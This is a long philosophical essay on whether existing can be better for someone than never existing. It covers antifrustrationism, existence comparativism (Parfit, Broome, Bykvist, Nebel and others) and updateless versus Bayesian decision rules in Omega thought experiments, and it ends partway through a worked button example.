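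Designed gladness is also a problem for desire-satisfaction theories, which hold that a person's well-being consists in getting what she wants. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when the person forms it. An example is an adult's new desire to live past the age of five. People do have such desires. When a school friend told Hemmerich about Euler's identity, an equation linking e, i and π, he wanted it to be true because it was beautiful. He still wants it to be true, although he has since learned of the proofs.

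Only someone who exists can form the desire to have existed, so that desire is always trivially satisfied. If a creature's well-being is the total strength of its satisfied desires, the engineer can make its life as good as she likes by strengthening its desire to have existed, without changing the scrubbing at all. Hemmerich finds it implausible that gaining trivially satisfied desires makes anyone better off.

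The source of the creature's gladness doesn't matter for its own decisions, because the minimal account of rationality requires only that its attitudes cohere. The engineer, however, is deciding whether there will be anyone who is glad to exist. That gladness might still help her choose between settings, since if she is going to build a creature anyway, it is arguably better to build one that won't resent being created.

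### Antifrustrationism

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), the philosopher Christoph Fehige assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He concludes that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference at all, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Having a frustrated preference is worse than both. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

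The philosopher Peter Singer once tentatively suggested a similar view and compared it to a ledger. Creating a want enters a debit, and satisfying the want cancels it. The best possible balance is therefore zero, the same as if nobody ever had the want.

Roy's mind that wants only to create a flower, and never can, makes a simple test. Compare it with a similar mind that succeeds, and with a world that contains no minds at all. Suppose the want for a flower has a strength of 10. Hemmerich gives formulas for four ways of working out well-being from desires:

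- Totalism adds up the strengths of the satisfied desires.
- Differentialism subtracts the strengths of the unsatisfied desires from those of the satisfied ones.
- Proportionalism divides the strength of the satisfied desires by the strength of all desires.
- Antifrustrationism ignores satisfied desires and subtracts the strengths of the unsatisfied ones from zero.

| | No one | Wants a flower and makes it | Wants a flower and never can |
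|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Differentialism | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Proportionalism | 0 ÷ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Hemmerich's formulas measure the well-being of someone who exists, so applying them to an empty world extends them beyond that use. Proportionalism then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The other three formulas give zero because there are no desires to add up.

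Of the three views that give the empty world a value, only antifrustrationism makes it exactly as good as the world with the successful flower-maker. Totalists see nothing wrong with creating the mind that can never make its flower, since they score a world with that mind the same as the empty world. In their favour, Roy points out that creating the mind affects nobody else. But differentialists and antifrustrationists can both agree with Roy's reader that the unsatisfied want makes creating the mind bad, even though the mind doesn't regret existing.

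Suppose the engineer makes the same mind extremely glad to exist by adding a desire of strength 1,000 to have existed. Its well-being rises from −10 to 990 by the differentialist formula but stays at −10 by the antifrustrationist formula. On Fehige's view, then, no amount of built-in gladness can make up for a life of frustration, which is a considerable advantage. Unfortunately, on his view, gladness that a person has come to through living can't make up for it either.

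### One frustrated want

A woman might have a long and happy life, love her family, enjoy her work and be very glad to have existed. Her only frustrated preference might be a mild wish to learn the piano. If that wish has a strength of 1, the antifrustrationist score for her whole life is −1. The score if she had never existed is 0, so on this view it would have been better, other things being equal, if she had never existed. According to Hemmerich, Fehige accepts this conclusion.

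Most people would find the conclusion hard to believe, and it is especially awkward for a theory that counts only preferences. The woman prefers her own world to the empty one, contrary to the theory, and nobody in the empty world has a preference either way. Defenders of Fehige's view can reply that the empty world wouldn't frustrate her preference to have existed, because nobody there would have it. That is true, but it explains only why nobody in the empty world would have a complaint, not why the woman is mistaken to prefer her own world.

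Singer suggested avoiding the problem by allowing each life some frustration before it counts as bad. If the allowance is 50, the happy woman's score rises from −1 to 49. Singer conceded that this seems ad hoc, since nothing in the theory explains where the allowance comes from or how large it should be. The allowance also contradicts Fehige's main claim if creating no one still scores zero. The successful flower-maker would then score 50, and a world with more satisfied flower-makers would be better.

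Defenders of antifrustrationism have better answers than this. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which has surveyed a family of similar views, argues that a life can be worth living for its positive roles. Fehige's comparison holds only when other things are equal, and they rarely are. If a nurse has frustrated wants with a total strength of 20 but prevents frustration with a strength of 500 in her patients, the world is much better with her in it. This answer can explain why many real lives are worth living, but not why the life of a hermit who is happy and useful to nobody would be.

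The same organisation points out that an antifrustrationist can still think dying early is bad for a person, because death can frustrate preferences and ruin life projects even if the person never experiences the loss. So on this view the happy woman has good reason to go on living, although her life is worse than never existing. Fehige's side can borrow Williams's idea of a categorical desire and say that the historian's desire to finish her book gives her something to lose by dying, whereas never existing would have frustrated no desire.

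But the answer about death depends on how much frustration each outcome brings. Suppose that dying today would frustrate the historian's wants with a total strength of 100. If she lives, she will finish the book but form new wants over the next thirty years, and those that are frustrated will have a total strength of 150. If only frustration counts, she does better to die today, however many of her wants would be satisfied in those thirty years. An antifrustrationist can avoid this result by supposing that her wish to live is stronger than all her later frustrated wants combined, which may be true of many people but surely isn't true of everyone.

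### Losing wants and gaining them

Hemmerich raises two more objections, both about people who lose their desires. Anna is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, and she does. None of her desires is unsatisfied, so antifrustrationism implies that she is as well off as anyone could be. The proportionalist formula also gives her the highest possible score. Yet she doesn't seem to be doing well. Defenders can't explain this by pointing to the great frustration that real depression often involves, including the wish to feel better, because Hemmerich stipulates that Anna has no such wish.

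Beth is in prison and badly wants to be free. She could escape through a secret tunnel, with a small risk of getting caught. Another prisoner offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom permanently. Her other wants would be about equally frustrated inside prison and outside. If only frustration matters, she should take the pill, because it removes the frustration without the risk. Hemmerich thinks this is absurd. Fehige's side might answer that Beth also wants nobody to tamper with her desires, and that taking the pill would frustrate this want. This answer works only if that want is strong enough and the pill doesn't remove it too.

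A different pill raises a problem for the rival theories. Suppose Beth's desire for freedom has a strength of 100, and someone offers her a pill that would leave that desire unchanged but make her want, with a strength of 200, to have lived past the age of five. Differentialism implies that the pill would raise her well-being from −100 to 100, even though she would still be in the same cell. Totalists and proportionalists also have to say that the pill improves her life. Antifrustrationists can say that it doesn't, which is much more plausible.

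Hemmerich thinks desire-satisfaction theorists probably face one of two problems. If new satisfied desires make a person better off, then trivial ones do too. If they don't, nothing could improve Anna's life, because all her desires are already satisfied. He recommends rejecting antifrustrationism, but he thinks trivially satisfied desires challenge the other theories as well.

The happy woman and the sewer creature would both be glad to exist, so a theory that counts the woman's gladness in favour of creating her has to explain why the creature's doesn't count equally. The strength of the preference can't be the explanation, because the engineer can make the creature's preference as strong as she likes. The obvious difference is that the woman is glad because she has a family and work she enjoys. But then her family and work count in favour of creating her, rather than her gladness, and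 she might have had both without ever asking herself whether she was glad to exist.

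## Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

Roy denied that anyone can want her own birth for her own benefit. Whether that is right depends on whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. If the woman at the boxes has a life that is better for her in this way, she can prefer to have existed for the same reason she prefers health to illness. If nobody can compare the two from her standpoint, her preference seems to have no basis in her own interests, however strong it is.

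Existence comparativism is the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. It doesn't imply that being alive is good in itself. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) ask in *The Value of Existence* whether a life of a certain quality can be better for a person than no life at all.

The dispute also matters for ethics. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a choice between two futures that contain the same number of people, but different people. Everyone in the first future has an excellent life, and everyone in the second has a hellish one. The choice makes no difference to anyone alive now. The first future is obviously better. Yet according to a popular principle, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If existing can't be better for anyone than never existing, the first future isn't better for anyone, and the principle wrongly implies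 that it isn't better. Most philosophers respond by giving up the principle, but comparativists can keep a version of it.

### The argument of Parfit and Broome

Parfit raised the main objection to comparativism in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the philosopher John Broome later stated it more fully. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that existing is better for the woman than never existing.
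2. Then never existing is worse for her than existing.
3. So if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her.
4. But if she had never existed, there would have been no one for it to be worse for.
5. So existing isn't better for her than never existing.

Swapping "better" and "worse" gives an equally good argument that existing can't be worse for someone than never existing, even if her whole life is agony.

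Someone who accepts the conclusion can still say that creating people does them good or harm. Parfit thought that a person's life can be good for her without being better for her than the alternative. Bykvist (2007) develops this idea in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* by distinguishing absolute benefits from comparative ones. A treatment that eases a dying patient's pain without ending it leaves her better off than she would have been, but still in a bad state, so it benefits her only comparatively. Someone who has to cause you severe pain and chooses the mildest available harms you absolutely, even though no other choice would have left you better off. In Bykvist's view, creating people can benefit or harm them absolutely but never comparatively.

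Rabenberg (2024) disputes this fallback too. *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone* argues that outcomes are never good or bad for people in the absolute sense, though one outcome may still be better for a person than another. If Rabenberg is right, anyone who rejects comparativism cannot say that creating a miserable person is wrong because her life is bad for her.

Comparativists have to reject some part of the argument. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg rejects the move from "better" to "worse" between steps 1 and 2, though it looks like the safest one. He holds that existing is better for a happy person than never existing, but denies that never existing is worse for her. Bykvist calls this desperate, since to say that one thing is worse than another is just to say that the second is better than the first, as with "shorter" and "taller". Other comparativists have looked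 for the mistake later in the argument.

### Zero well-being for the absent person

The philosopher Melinda Roberts denies step 4. She imagines Nora, whose life isn't worth living. In a world where Nora never exists, she has no properties, and Roberts reasons that an empty set of properties adds up to a well-being of zero. If Nora's actual well-being is −10, she would have been better off by 10 had she never existed.

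Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that this is contradictory, because having a well-being of zero is itself a property. A person has to exist to be doing neither well nor badly.

*On the value of coming into existence* (Holtug 2001) also defends comparativism and argues for giving never existing a value of zero. If nothing good or bad ever happens to a person who exists, her life has zero value for her. Nothing good or bad happens to someone who never exists either, so we can give never existing the same value.

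According to Bykvist, Holtug is wrong to speak of someone "who does not exist" as if there were a person who lacks good and bad things. If "neutral for her" describes a relation between a state of affairs and a person, it can't apply when there is no such person.

A defender of the zero could reply that "neutral for her" means only "not good for her and not bad for her", which is true of someone who never exists. Bykvist shows that this definition has strange results. The number six would be neutral for everybody. Your toothache would be neutral for a person who never exists, and therefore better for her than it is for you. Egalitarianism would also be too easy to refute, because egalitarians would have to worry about the gap between us and all the people who never exist, whose well-being would be zero. A world in which everyone has an equally happy life would still be very unequal, and we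 could make it perfectly equal only by reducing everyone's well-being to zero.

These objections are convincing, but they count only against assigning a value of zero to never existing. Johansson's *Being and Betterness* (2010) argues that Holtug and Roberts get both the metaphysics and the theory of value wrong, but that existing can still be better for someone than never existing.

### What a guardian angel would prefer

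Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that if the woman had never existed, that would not have been worse for her, but they deny that comparativism implies otherwise. They think the mistake is moving from step 2, "never existing *is* worse for her", to step 3, "never existing *would have been* worse for her".

They treat "better for" as a relation between two states of affairs and a person. The relation can hold only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist even if they never come about, much as a chess position exists even if no game ever reaches it. While the woman is alive, all three exist, and her life can be better for her than the state in which she never exists. But a person isn't abstract, so if she had never existed, the person would have been missing from the relation, and nothing would have been better or worse for her.

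Preferences work the same way. The woman may prefer this world to one without her. If she had never existed, she wouldn't have preferred anything, but it doesn't follow that she has no preference now. Parfit came close to this point when he wrote that, because a person does exist, we can refer to him when we describe the world in which he never existed.

According to an old Jewish saying, life is so terrible that it would be better never to have been born, "But who is so lucky? Not one in a hundred thousand!" Freud called this a nonsensical joke, on the grounds that nothing is good for someone who isn't born. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010), in *Better to Be Than Not to Be?*, point out that it would be nonsensical even if comparativism were true. On that view, a living person can say that never existing is better for her than the life she has, but it is still a mistake to count people who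 were never born as lucky.

*Glad to be alive* (2023) defends a similar view, arguing that critics of comparativism overlook an ambiguity that arises when the standards of comparison depend on which alternative is realized. In a case from Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, you will prefer being single if you marry and prefer being married if you stay single. Whether marriage is better for you by your own standards therefore depends on whether you use the standards you would have if married or those you would have if single. In the woman's case, only the alternative in which she exists includes any standards of hers.

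Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue that existing can be better for a person than never existing, even though she has no level of well-being in a world where she never exists. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about her. One outcome is better for her than another if and only if the angel would prefer it for her sake. If she exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one in which she is better off. If she exists in only one, the angel prefers that outcome if her life there is good, and the other if her life is bad.

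The angel may only be a way to find out what is better for someone, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also consider using it as an analysis, on which A is better for a person than B if and only if one ought to prefer A to B for her sake. They admit that this is circular if "for her sake" means "caring only about what is better for her". We might still learn something from it about how the ideas connect. But a critic who thinks that existing can't be better for anyone will also deny that an angel could prefer a person's existence because it is better for that person.

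### Bykvist's case against comparative benefit

Bykvist agrees that a guardian angel could wish, for the woman's sake, that she had never existed, but he explains the wish differently. A vaccine is good because of the illness it prevents, and never existing would similarly have prevented everything bad in a terrible life. The angel can want those bad things not to happen to the woman without thinking that the woman would have been better off, since the woman wouldn't have existed. Bykvist says that never existing can be "preventively" better for a person in this sense, but that nobody can enjoy the improvement.

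This explanation also covers good lives. Never existing would have prevented everything good in the happy woman's life, so her angel can be glad that she exists. Bykvist thinks that he and Rabinowicz agree more than they disagree. They agree about what the angel prefers and that nothing has value for someone who never exists, but they disagree about whether the angel's preference shows that existing is better for the woman.

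Bykvist holds that a comparative benefit has to be a gain. Someone who wins the lottery gains because she would have been poorer without the ticket. The happy woman would not have been worse off without her life, so she hasn't gained anything by getting it. The argument of Parfit and Broome succeeds if "better for" implies a gain, but fails at step 3 if it means only "preferable for her sake".

Bykvist's *Being and Well-Being* (2015) later revised the test to ask whether a state could make things better for you, rather than whether a state that is better for you would still be better for you if it came about. Exercise could make things better for you, but never existing couldn't, because you wouldn't exist in any world where it came about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can accept this and still ask why a state must be able to improve someone's situation before her angel can rank it.

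Bykvist also argues that comparisons which hold only if the person exists are useless for making decisions. Suppose Prometheus has the blueprint of a man whose life would be wretched, and nobody else's interests are at stake. It seems reasonable that an act is wrong if its outcome is worse for someone and better for no one, and that it isn't wrong if its outcome is worse for no one. If Prometheus creates the man, existing is worse for the man than never existing, so creating him is wrong. If Prometheus doesn't create him, there is no man for whom existing would be worse, so creating him would not have been wrong. Prometheus would have to know whether he was going to create the man before he could work out whether creating him was wrong.

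The result is even odder if he must create one of two wretched men. Whichever one he creates, he acts wrongly, though creating the other would have been permissible.

Bykvist concedes that comparativists can avoid this by revising the principles. For example, Prometheus could ask whether an outcome would be worse for anyone who would exist if it came about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, following a suggestion of Holtug's, revise the popular principle about outcomes similarly. Bykvist objects that Prometheus learns nothing from the revised theory about what to do that he couldn't have learned by asking how good or bad each man's life would be. That may be so, but it shows only that Prometheus doesn't need the comparison, and the woman at the boxes may still want to know whether it is true.

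### Hypothetical people and possible lives

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, find the guardian angel analysis unstable. While Prometheus is deciding whether to create the wretched man, the angel ought to prefer, for the man's sake, that he never exist, so on this analysis never existing is better for him. If Prometheus takes the angel's advice and destroys the blueprint, there will never be such a man, so nothing is better for him than anything else. It would be peculiar for a decision to stop being better for someone as soon as it is final.

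Arrhenius and Rabinowicz thought their original wording had invited a misunderstanding, so they reworded the device to describe what the angel prefers instead of what she would choose. Anyone who holds that future people are as real as present ones can give a further reply. If Prometheus is going to destroy the blueprint, then even while he is deciding, there is no man for whom anything is better. Prometheus only finds this out when he decides. But then, whenever the angel successfully argues against creating someone, she has acted for no one's sake, which fits poorly with her role as a guardian.

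Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve avoid the problem by letting the comparison hold whether or not the person ever exists. They accept that a person has no well-being in a situation where she doesn't exist, but they think we can talk about her interests as long as she exists in at least one of the situations we are comparing. For example, Admiral Nelson never had a son with Emma Hamilton. If we describe such a son in enough detail, and suppose he would have had a great life, they see nothing mysterious in saying that it is worse for him never to have been born. In their view, it is like saying that the Pope is worse off for having stayed single, if he would have been happily married.

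The Pope, however, is someone we can refer to. A description of Nelson's son, however long, might fit several possible boys or none in particular, which is a long-standing problem with merely possible people. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that in ordinary talk a person is both a concrete thing and a set of descriptions that evaluators link across situations. That may be right, but a set of descriptions can't suffer or be happy, and it isn't clear why anyone should do something for its sake.

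Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, propose treating "better for" as a relation between two possible lives, where a possible life is a way things might go for a given person. When we say that exercise is better for Ann than idleness, we rank the life in which she exercises above the one in which she doesn't. Ann herself is not one of the things being related, so the relation can hold even if she never exists.

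They also object that the metaphysical argument against comparativism proves too much, because its crucial premise implies that no world is better than any other for anyone. On a strict version of the premise, for example, exercise is better for Ann only if it would be better for her whichever world were actual. But Ann might never have existed, and then nothing would have been better for her. So exercise isn't better for her even now, which is absurd. Broome's argument may escape this objection, because it depends only on what would be true if one of the outcomes being compared came about, and Ann exists whether or not she exercises.

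Ranking possible lives doesn't settle the dispute, since never existing hardly seems to be a life. One could include it in the ranking as a limiting case, a way things might go for Ann in which nothing happens to her. Or one could rank only lives in which she exists. Greaves and Cusbert's analysis is compatible with both options, and they say it neither requires comparativism nor counts against it. If they are right, the metaphysics of people who never exist can't refute comparativism, and we have to decide by thinking about value.

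### What follows if a good life is better than none

Some of those considerations count against comparativism. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine Fiona and Georgina, both ill, and a doctor who can treat only one of them. Fiona would have a lifetime well-being of 70 if treated, and Georgina would have 69. Whoever isn't treated would have zero, the level at which a life is neither better nor worse than none. Fairness plausibly requires giving them equal chances of treatment. Suppose instead that neither woman exists yet and that exactly one of them will. If existing is a benefit like any other, fairness seems to require giving them equal chances of existing. But it doesn't seem unfair to Georgina to make sure that Fiona is the one who exists.

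Comparativism can also lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Suppose ten people have lives worth 100 each. If a life at 1 is better than no life, then raising the ten to 101 and adding 990 people at 1 is better for all thousand people. Giving all thousand lives worth 3 instead raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality, so it seems better still. A thousand people at 3 are therefore better than ten at 100.

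Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge this result and suggest that it might be a reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, or to doubt that an outcome is better whenever it would be better for everyone. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suspect that benefits from being created have less moral force than benefits to people who exist anyway, but don't explain why. Both responses separate what is better for a person from what others ought to do about it. The woman at the boxes could therefore be right that her life is better for her than never existing, even if this gave Prometheus little or no reason to create her.

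### Worse for the miserable but not better for the happy

Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, sets the metaphysical argument aside and looks for a view that fits two common judgements. One is that creating someone whose life is nothing but suffering harms her. The other is that there seems to be no moral reason to create a happy person just because she would be happy. Nebel proposes asymmetric comparativism, the view that a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is "incommensurable" with never existing, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

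A good life and never existing can't be equally good for someone, because some good lives are better than others. If a life at welfare level 50 were exactly as good as never existing, a life at level 60 would be better than never existing, and Nebel thinks no life is.

The explanation starts from conditional desires. You may want to scratch your nose on the condition that it itches. If it itches and you scratch it, the desire is satisfied. If it itches and you can't reach it, the desire is frustrated. If it never itches, the desire is cancelled. Having this desire commits you to preferring both satisfaction and cancellation to frustration, but it doesn't commit you to preferring having an itch and scratching it to having no itch.

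Nebel extends this to what is good for people. For example, pleasure may be good for a being only on the condition that the being is conscious. That would explain why we don't pity rocks for having no fun. If everything good for a person depends on some condition that requires her to exist, never existing cancels all these goods. A happy life satisfies them, which is no better than cancelling them, while a miserable life frustrates them, which is worse than cancelling them.

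The same idea helps explain judgments about early death. Suppose an asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow. Ziggy is a newly conceived embryo and Addie is twenty, and each would otherwise live happily to eighty. Ziggy would lose twenty more years than Addie, but many people think the asteroid would be worse for her. If both faced miserable lives instead, the asteroid would spare Ziggy more suffering, so it seems better for him than for her. Nebel explains this by saying that Ziggy hasn't yet acquired most of the capacities and desires on which the goods of a human life depend, so death would mostly cancel his goods instead of frustrating them. It would then be natural to treat never existing as the extreme case. People who think the asteroid would be worse for Ziggy will have less reason to accept any of this.

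Nebel's view resembles Fehige's antifrustrationism, which implies that a single unfulfilled wish to learn the piano makes a happy woman's life worse than never existing. But Nebel can say that her life is incommensurable with never existing, even with that wish unfulfilled.

This answer faces an obvious objection. The unfulfilled wish makes her life worse than never existing in one respect, and none of her joys makes it better in any respect. So isn't it worse overall? The same reasoning would forbid creating a million happy people along with one slightly unhappy one, since this would be worse for one person and better for nobody. Nebel replies that the reasoning relies on a false principle. Suppose Prometheus can choose among three outcomes, with the numbers showing how good each life would be:

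| | Ida | Jon | Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 50 | 60 | Never exists |
| Outcome B | 60 | Never exists | 50 |
| Outcome C | Never exists | 50 | 60 |

B is better than A for Ida and, on Nebel's view, worse for nobody, because a good life and never existing are incommensurable. Likewise, C is better than B for Kit, and A is better than C for Jon, with nobody worse off in either case. If an outcome were better overall whenever it was better for someone and worse for no one, B would be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. That is impossible, so the principle must be false if Nebel is right about incommensurability.

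The reply defeats the objection but leaves open how to weigh happy lives against unhappy ones. Nebel mentions that several theories could do this but doesn't choose among them. Without such a theory, it is unclear how much frustration a life can contain before it becomes worse than never existing.

Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. He concludes from this asymmetry that never existing is better than existing. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts such an asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, examines whether Benatar's view implies that death is better than going on living. Benatar says it does not, because death deprives people of good things and annihilates them.

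### "Better for me" and "preferred by me"

Suppose the woman at the boxes cares only about herself. The main positions give her different advice about what to prefer for her own sake:

| | If her life is good | If her life is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Comparativism | She should prefer having existed | She should prefer never having existed |
| Bykvist | She has gained nothing by existing, but can be glad of the good things in her life | She has lost nothing by existing, but can wish that the bad things had never happened |
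| Nebel | She may prefer either | She should prefer never having existed |

A person whose life is good can prefer having existed to never having existed without contradicting any of these arguments. This is true even of Broome's argument, because its step about what would have been true if she had never existed fails for preferences, as Bykvist accepts.

Bykvist objects to avoiding the metaphysics by defining "better for her" as "preferred by her", because people prefer many things that have nothing to do with their own well-being. A man may want a coral reef on the other side of the world to survive, but its survival after his death doesn't make his life go better. The definition would also imply that the engineer with the dial could make the sewer creature's existence better for it simply by making it glad to exist. So her preference for existing doesn't show that existing is better for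 her, though she can have that preference even if Broome's argument is right.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a man who has struggled and suffered for most of his life, with few pleasures or achievements. A neighbour tells him that his well-being is so low that his life isn't worth living, and he is reasonably insulted. He has treated people well, pursued noble aims without reaching them, and met his troubles with courage, and he thinks it valuable that he existed. They contrast him with a villain who has lived comfortably but repents at the end and judges it bad that he existed.

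Both men's preferences are coherent, and neither depends on whether existing was better for him. The same may be true of the woman at the boxes. If she is glad to have existed because of what she has done for her friends, she can still be glad even if Broome is right.

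## The utility of never existing

The woman at the boxes may be glad to have existed because of what she has done for her friends. If so, she is comparing whole worlds, and she can give a utility to worlds that don't contain her. Suppose she cares about her own life and also about whether her village has a well:

| | The village has a well | The village has no well |
|---|---|---|
| She exists | 10 | 4 |
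| She never exists | 7 | 0 |

These utilities are as coherent as any others. Other things being equal, she would rather exist, but she prefers a world with the well but not her (7) to one with her but no well (4).

The table contains no single utility of never existing, because there are many different worlds in which she never exists, and she may care about the differences between them. A rule that gives all of those worlds the same utility assumes that she is indifferent between them.

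Wei Dai described a choice of this kind. Omega asks someone whether it should destroy the world now or should have destroyed it a million years ago. In the second case, Omega would have acted on a prediction of her answer, and she would never have existed. Wei Dai and Fallenstein both think she should choose to have the world destroyed now, because humanity then at least gets the history it has already had. She only has to compare the two worlds to reach that answer.

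In *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, Fallenstein builds a simplified updateless theory on such comparisons. It lists possible worlds, each with a probability, and the situations in which the agent might have to choose. Each policy leads to an outcome in every world, which includes everything that matters to the agent's goals, and the agent should choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all the worlds. Fallenstein points out that nothing in this set-up marks the worlds in which the agent actually faces the choice, so worlds without her count as much as any others. Problems arise with rules that drop those worlds or set their utility to zero.

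### Three rules

In 2014, Fallenstein compared three rules for choosing a policy. Each rule sums over all possible worlds. P is the probability of a world before any observation, and u is the utility of what happens there if the agent follows the policy. The term m is 1 if the agent exists in that world under the policy and 0 if she doesn't. The value of m can depend on the policy because someone like Prometheus may create her only if he expects her to choose in a certain way.

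- The updateless rule maximises Σ P·u.
- The naive Bayesian rule maximises Σ P·m·u ÷ Σ P·m.
- The pseudo-Bayesian rule maximises Σ P·m·u.

The naive rule treats the agent's existence as evidence. It throws out the worlds in which she doesn't exist and divides the probabilities of the remaining worlds by the probability that she exists, so that they add up to one. The pseudo-Bayesian rule keeps the original probabilities and assigns a utility of zero to every world without her. Fallenstein interprets this as indifference, meaning that the agent still considers those worlds possible but doesn't care what happens in them.

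If every policy gives the agent the same chance of existing, the naive and pseudo-Bayesian rules always agree, because the naive rule just divides every pseudo-Bayesian score by the same number. They can still disagree with the updateless rule. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent who hears that the coin landed tails exists only in the tails world. Fallenstein's m concerns the version of the agent who has to decide, so it can be 0 even in a world where the same person is alive. Paying $100 then scores −100 by the naive rule and −50 by the pseudo-Bayesian rule, and refusing scores 0 by both. The updateless rule also counts the heads world, so paying scores higher than refusing.

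A problem that Fallenstein adapts from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh shows that updating can mislead people even when they all want the same thing. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to answer "heads" or "tails". If it lands tails, Omega asks only one of them, chosen at random. Humanity survives if everyone asked names the side that came up. The people all reason alike and want humanity to survive.

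If they all plan to say "tails", humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving. But for anyone who hears the question, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, because on tails she would almost certainly have heard nothing. If she acts on those odds and expects the others to do the same, she says "heads", and so would everyone else in her position. Humanity's chance of survival, judged from before the toss, then falls to 0.1%.

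### Adding a constant

Under the updateless rule, as in ordinary expected utility theory, adding a constant c to every utility raises every score by c and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The same is true of the naive rule. The numerator rises by c × Σ P·m, and dividing by Σ P·m leaves c.

The pseudo-Bayesian rule has no division to cancel the extra term, so its score becomes

Σ P·m·(u + c) = Σ P·m·u + c × Σ P·m

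The last sum is the agent's probability of existing under the policy. A positive constant therefore favours policies that make her more likely to exist, and a negative one favours policies that make her less likely to. With a large enough constant, the rule will recommend whatever gives her the best chance of existing, however bad the resulting life. (Multiplying every utility by a positive number is harmless under all three rules.)

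Fallenstein's simplest illustration is an Omega that creates an agent if and only if it predicts that she will press a button. Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, pressing scores the utility of the world that contains her and not pressing scores zero, so she presses if that utility is above zero. But whether it is depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. The naive rule does no better, because a policy of not pressing gives her no chance of existing, so its score is zero divided by zero. Under the updateless rule, she compares the world in which she exists with the world in which she doesn't, so she needs a utility for each.

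Fallenstein objects to the pseudo-Bayesian rule mainly because it introduces a utility for worlds without the agent, which has nothing to do with updating. People have intuitions about how evidence should change their probabilities, and perhaps also about how bad it would be never to have existed. But if the rule is only supposed to capture the intuitions about evidence, it shouldn't need that utility.

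### Two chances of existing

Suppose Prometheus decides whether to use a blueprint by predicting which of two policies the grown woman would follow. Policy A gives her a 0.9 chance of existing with a life worth 2, and policy B gives her a 0.1 chance of existing with a life worth 10. Nothing else she cares about depends on the policy, and never existing has a utility of n.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Recommendation |
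|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 10 | B |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | 1.8 | 1.0 | A |
| Pseudo-Bayesian, after subtracting 5 from every utility | −2.7 | 0.5 | B |
| Updateless | 1.8 + 0.1n | 1.0 + 0.9n | A if n is below 1, B if n is above 1 |

The pseudo-Bayesian recommendation changes even though the woman's preferences haven't. Subtracting 5 changes the utilities of the lives to −3 and 5, but the rule still assigns 0 to never existing. On the original scale, this is the same as raising the utility of never existing from 0 to 5, which makes it better than the life A offers. The recommendation changes once the amount subtracted exceeds 1, which is also the value of n at which the updateless recommendation changes.

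The naive rule avoids this problem because it ignores how likely she is to exist. It even ranks a one-in-a-million chance of a life worth 11 above a certain life worth 10. That is a strange recommendation for someone who is keen to exist, but less strange for someone with only a conditional preference, who has no view on whether she should exist and so doesn't mind a small chance of it. The updateless rule gives her no recommendation until she supplies a value for n, or at least says whether it is above or below 1.

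So the naive rule might seem to suit agents who care only about how their own lives go. Most people also care about things that would exist even if they didn't, such as the well, and Fallenstein's next case is about an agent who does.

### The button

Omega put a woman into suspended animation in 2014 and has just woken her. The year is 2100. It hands her a box with a red button and tells her that pressing it will cost her $1. (In Fallenstein's original version, pressing does something far worse, but Fallenstein later agreed with a reader that a loss of $1 would have made the point just as well.) Omega also tells her that one of two things is true:

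- Humanity is flourishing, and Omega predicted that she would press the button.
- Humanity has wiped itself out, and Omega predicted that she wouldn't.

In any other case, Omega would have woken her at the same time but not given her the button. She can't bring humanity back. Should she press the button?

Say that humanity was equally likely to flourish or die out, and that Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time. A flourishing humanity is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, and losing the dollar costs 1. There are then four possible worlds:

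| World | Probability | If she would press | If she wouldn't press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourishes, prediction right | 0.495 | Has the button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Humanity flourishes, prediction wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Has the button, 1,000 |
| Humanity extinct, prediction right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Has the button, 0 |
| Humanity extinct, prediction wrong | 0.005 | Has the button, −1 | No button, 0 |

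The updateless rule assigns a value of 499.5 to the policy of pressing and 500 to the policy of not pressing, so she shouldn't press. The difference is the dollar multiplied by her one-half chance of holding the button.

The naive rule counts only the worlds in which she holds the button. If she is someone who would press it, humanity flourishes in 99% of these worlds, weighted by probability, and pressing scores 989. If she wouldn't, humanity is extinct in 99% of them, and not pressing scores 10. So she should press under the naive rule.

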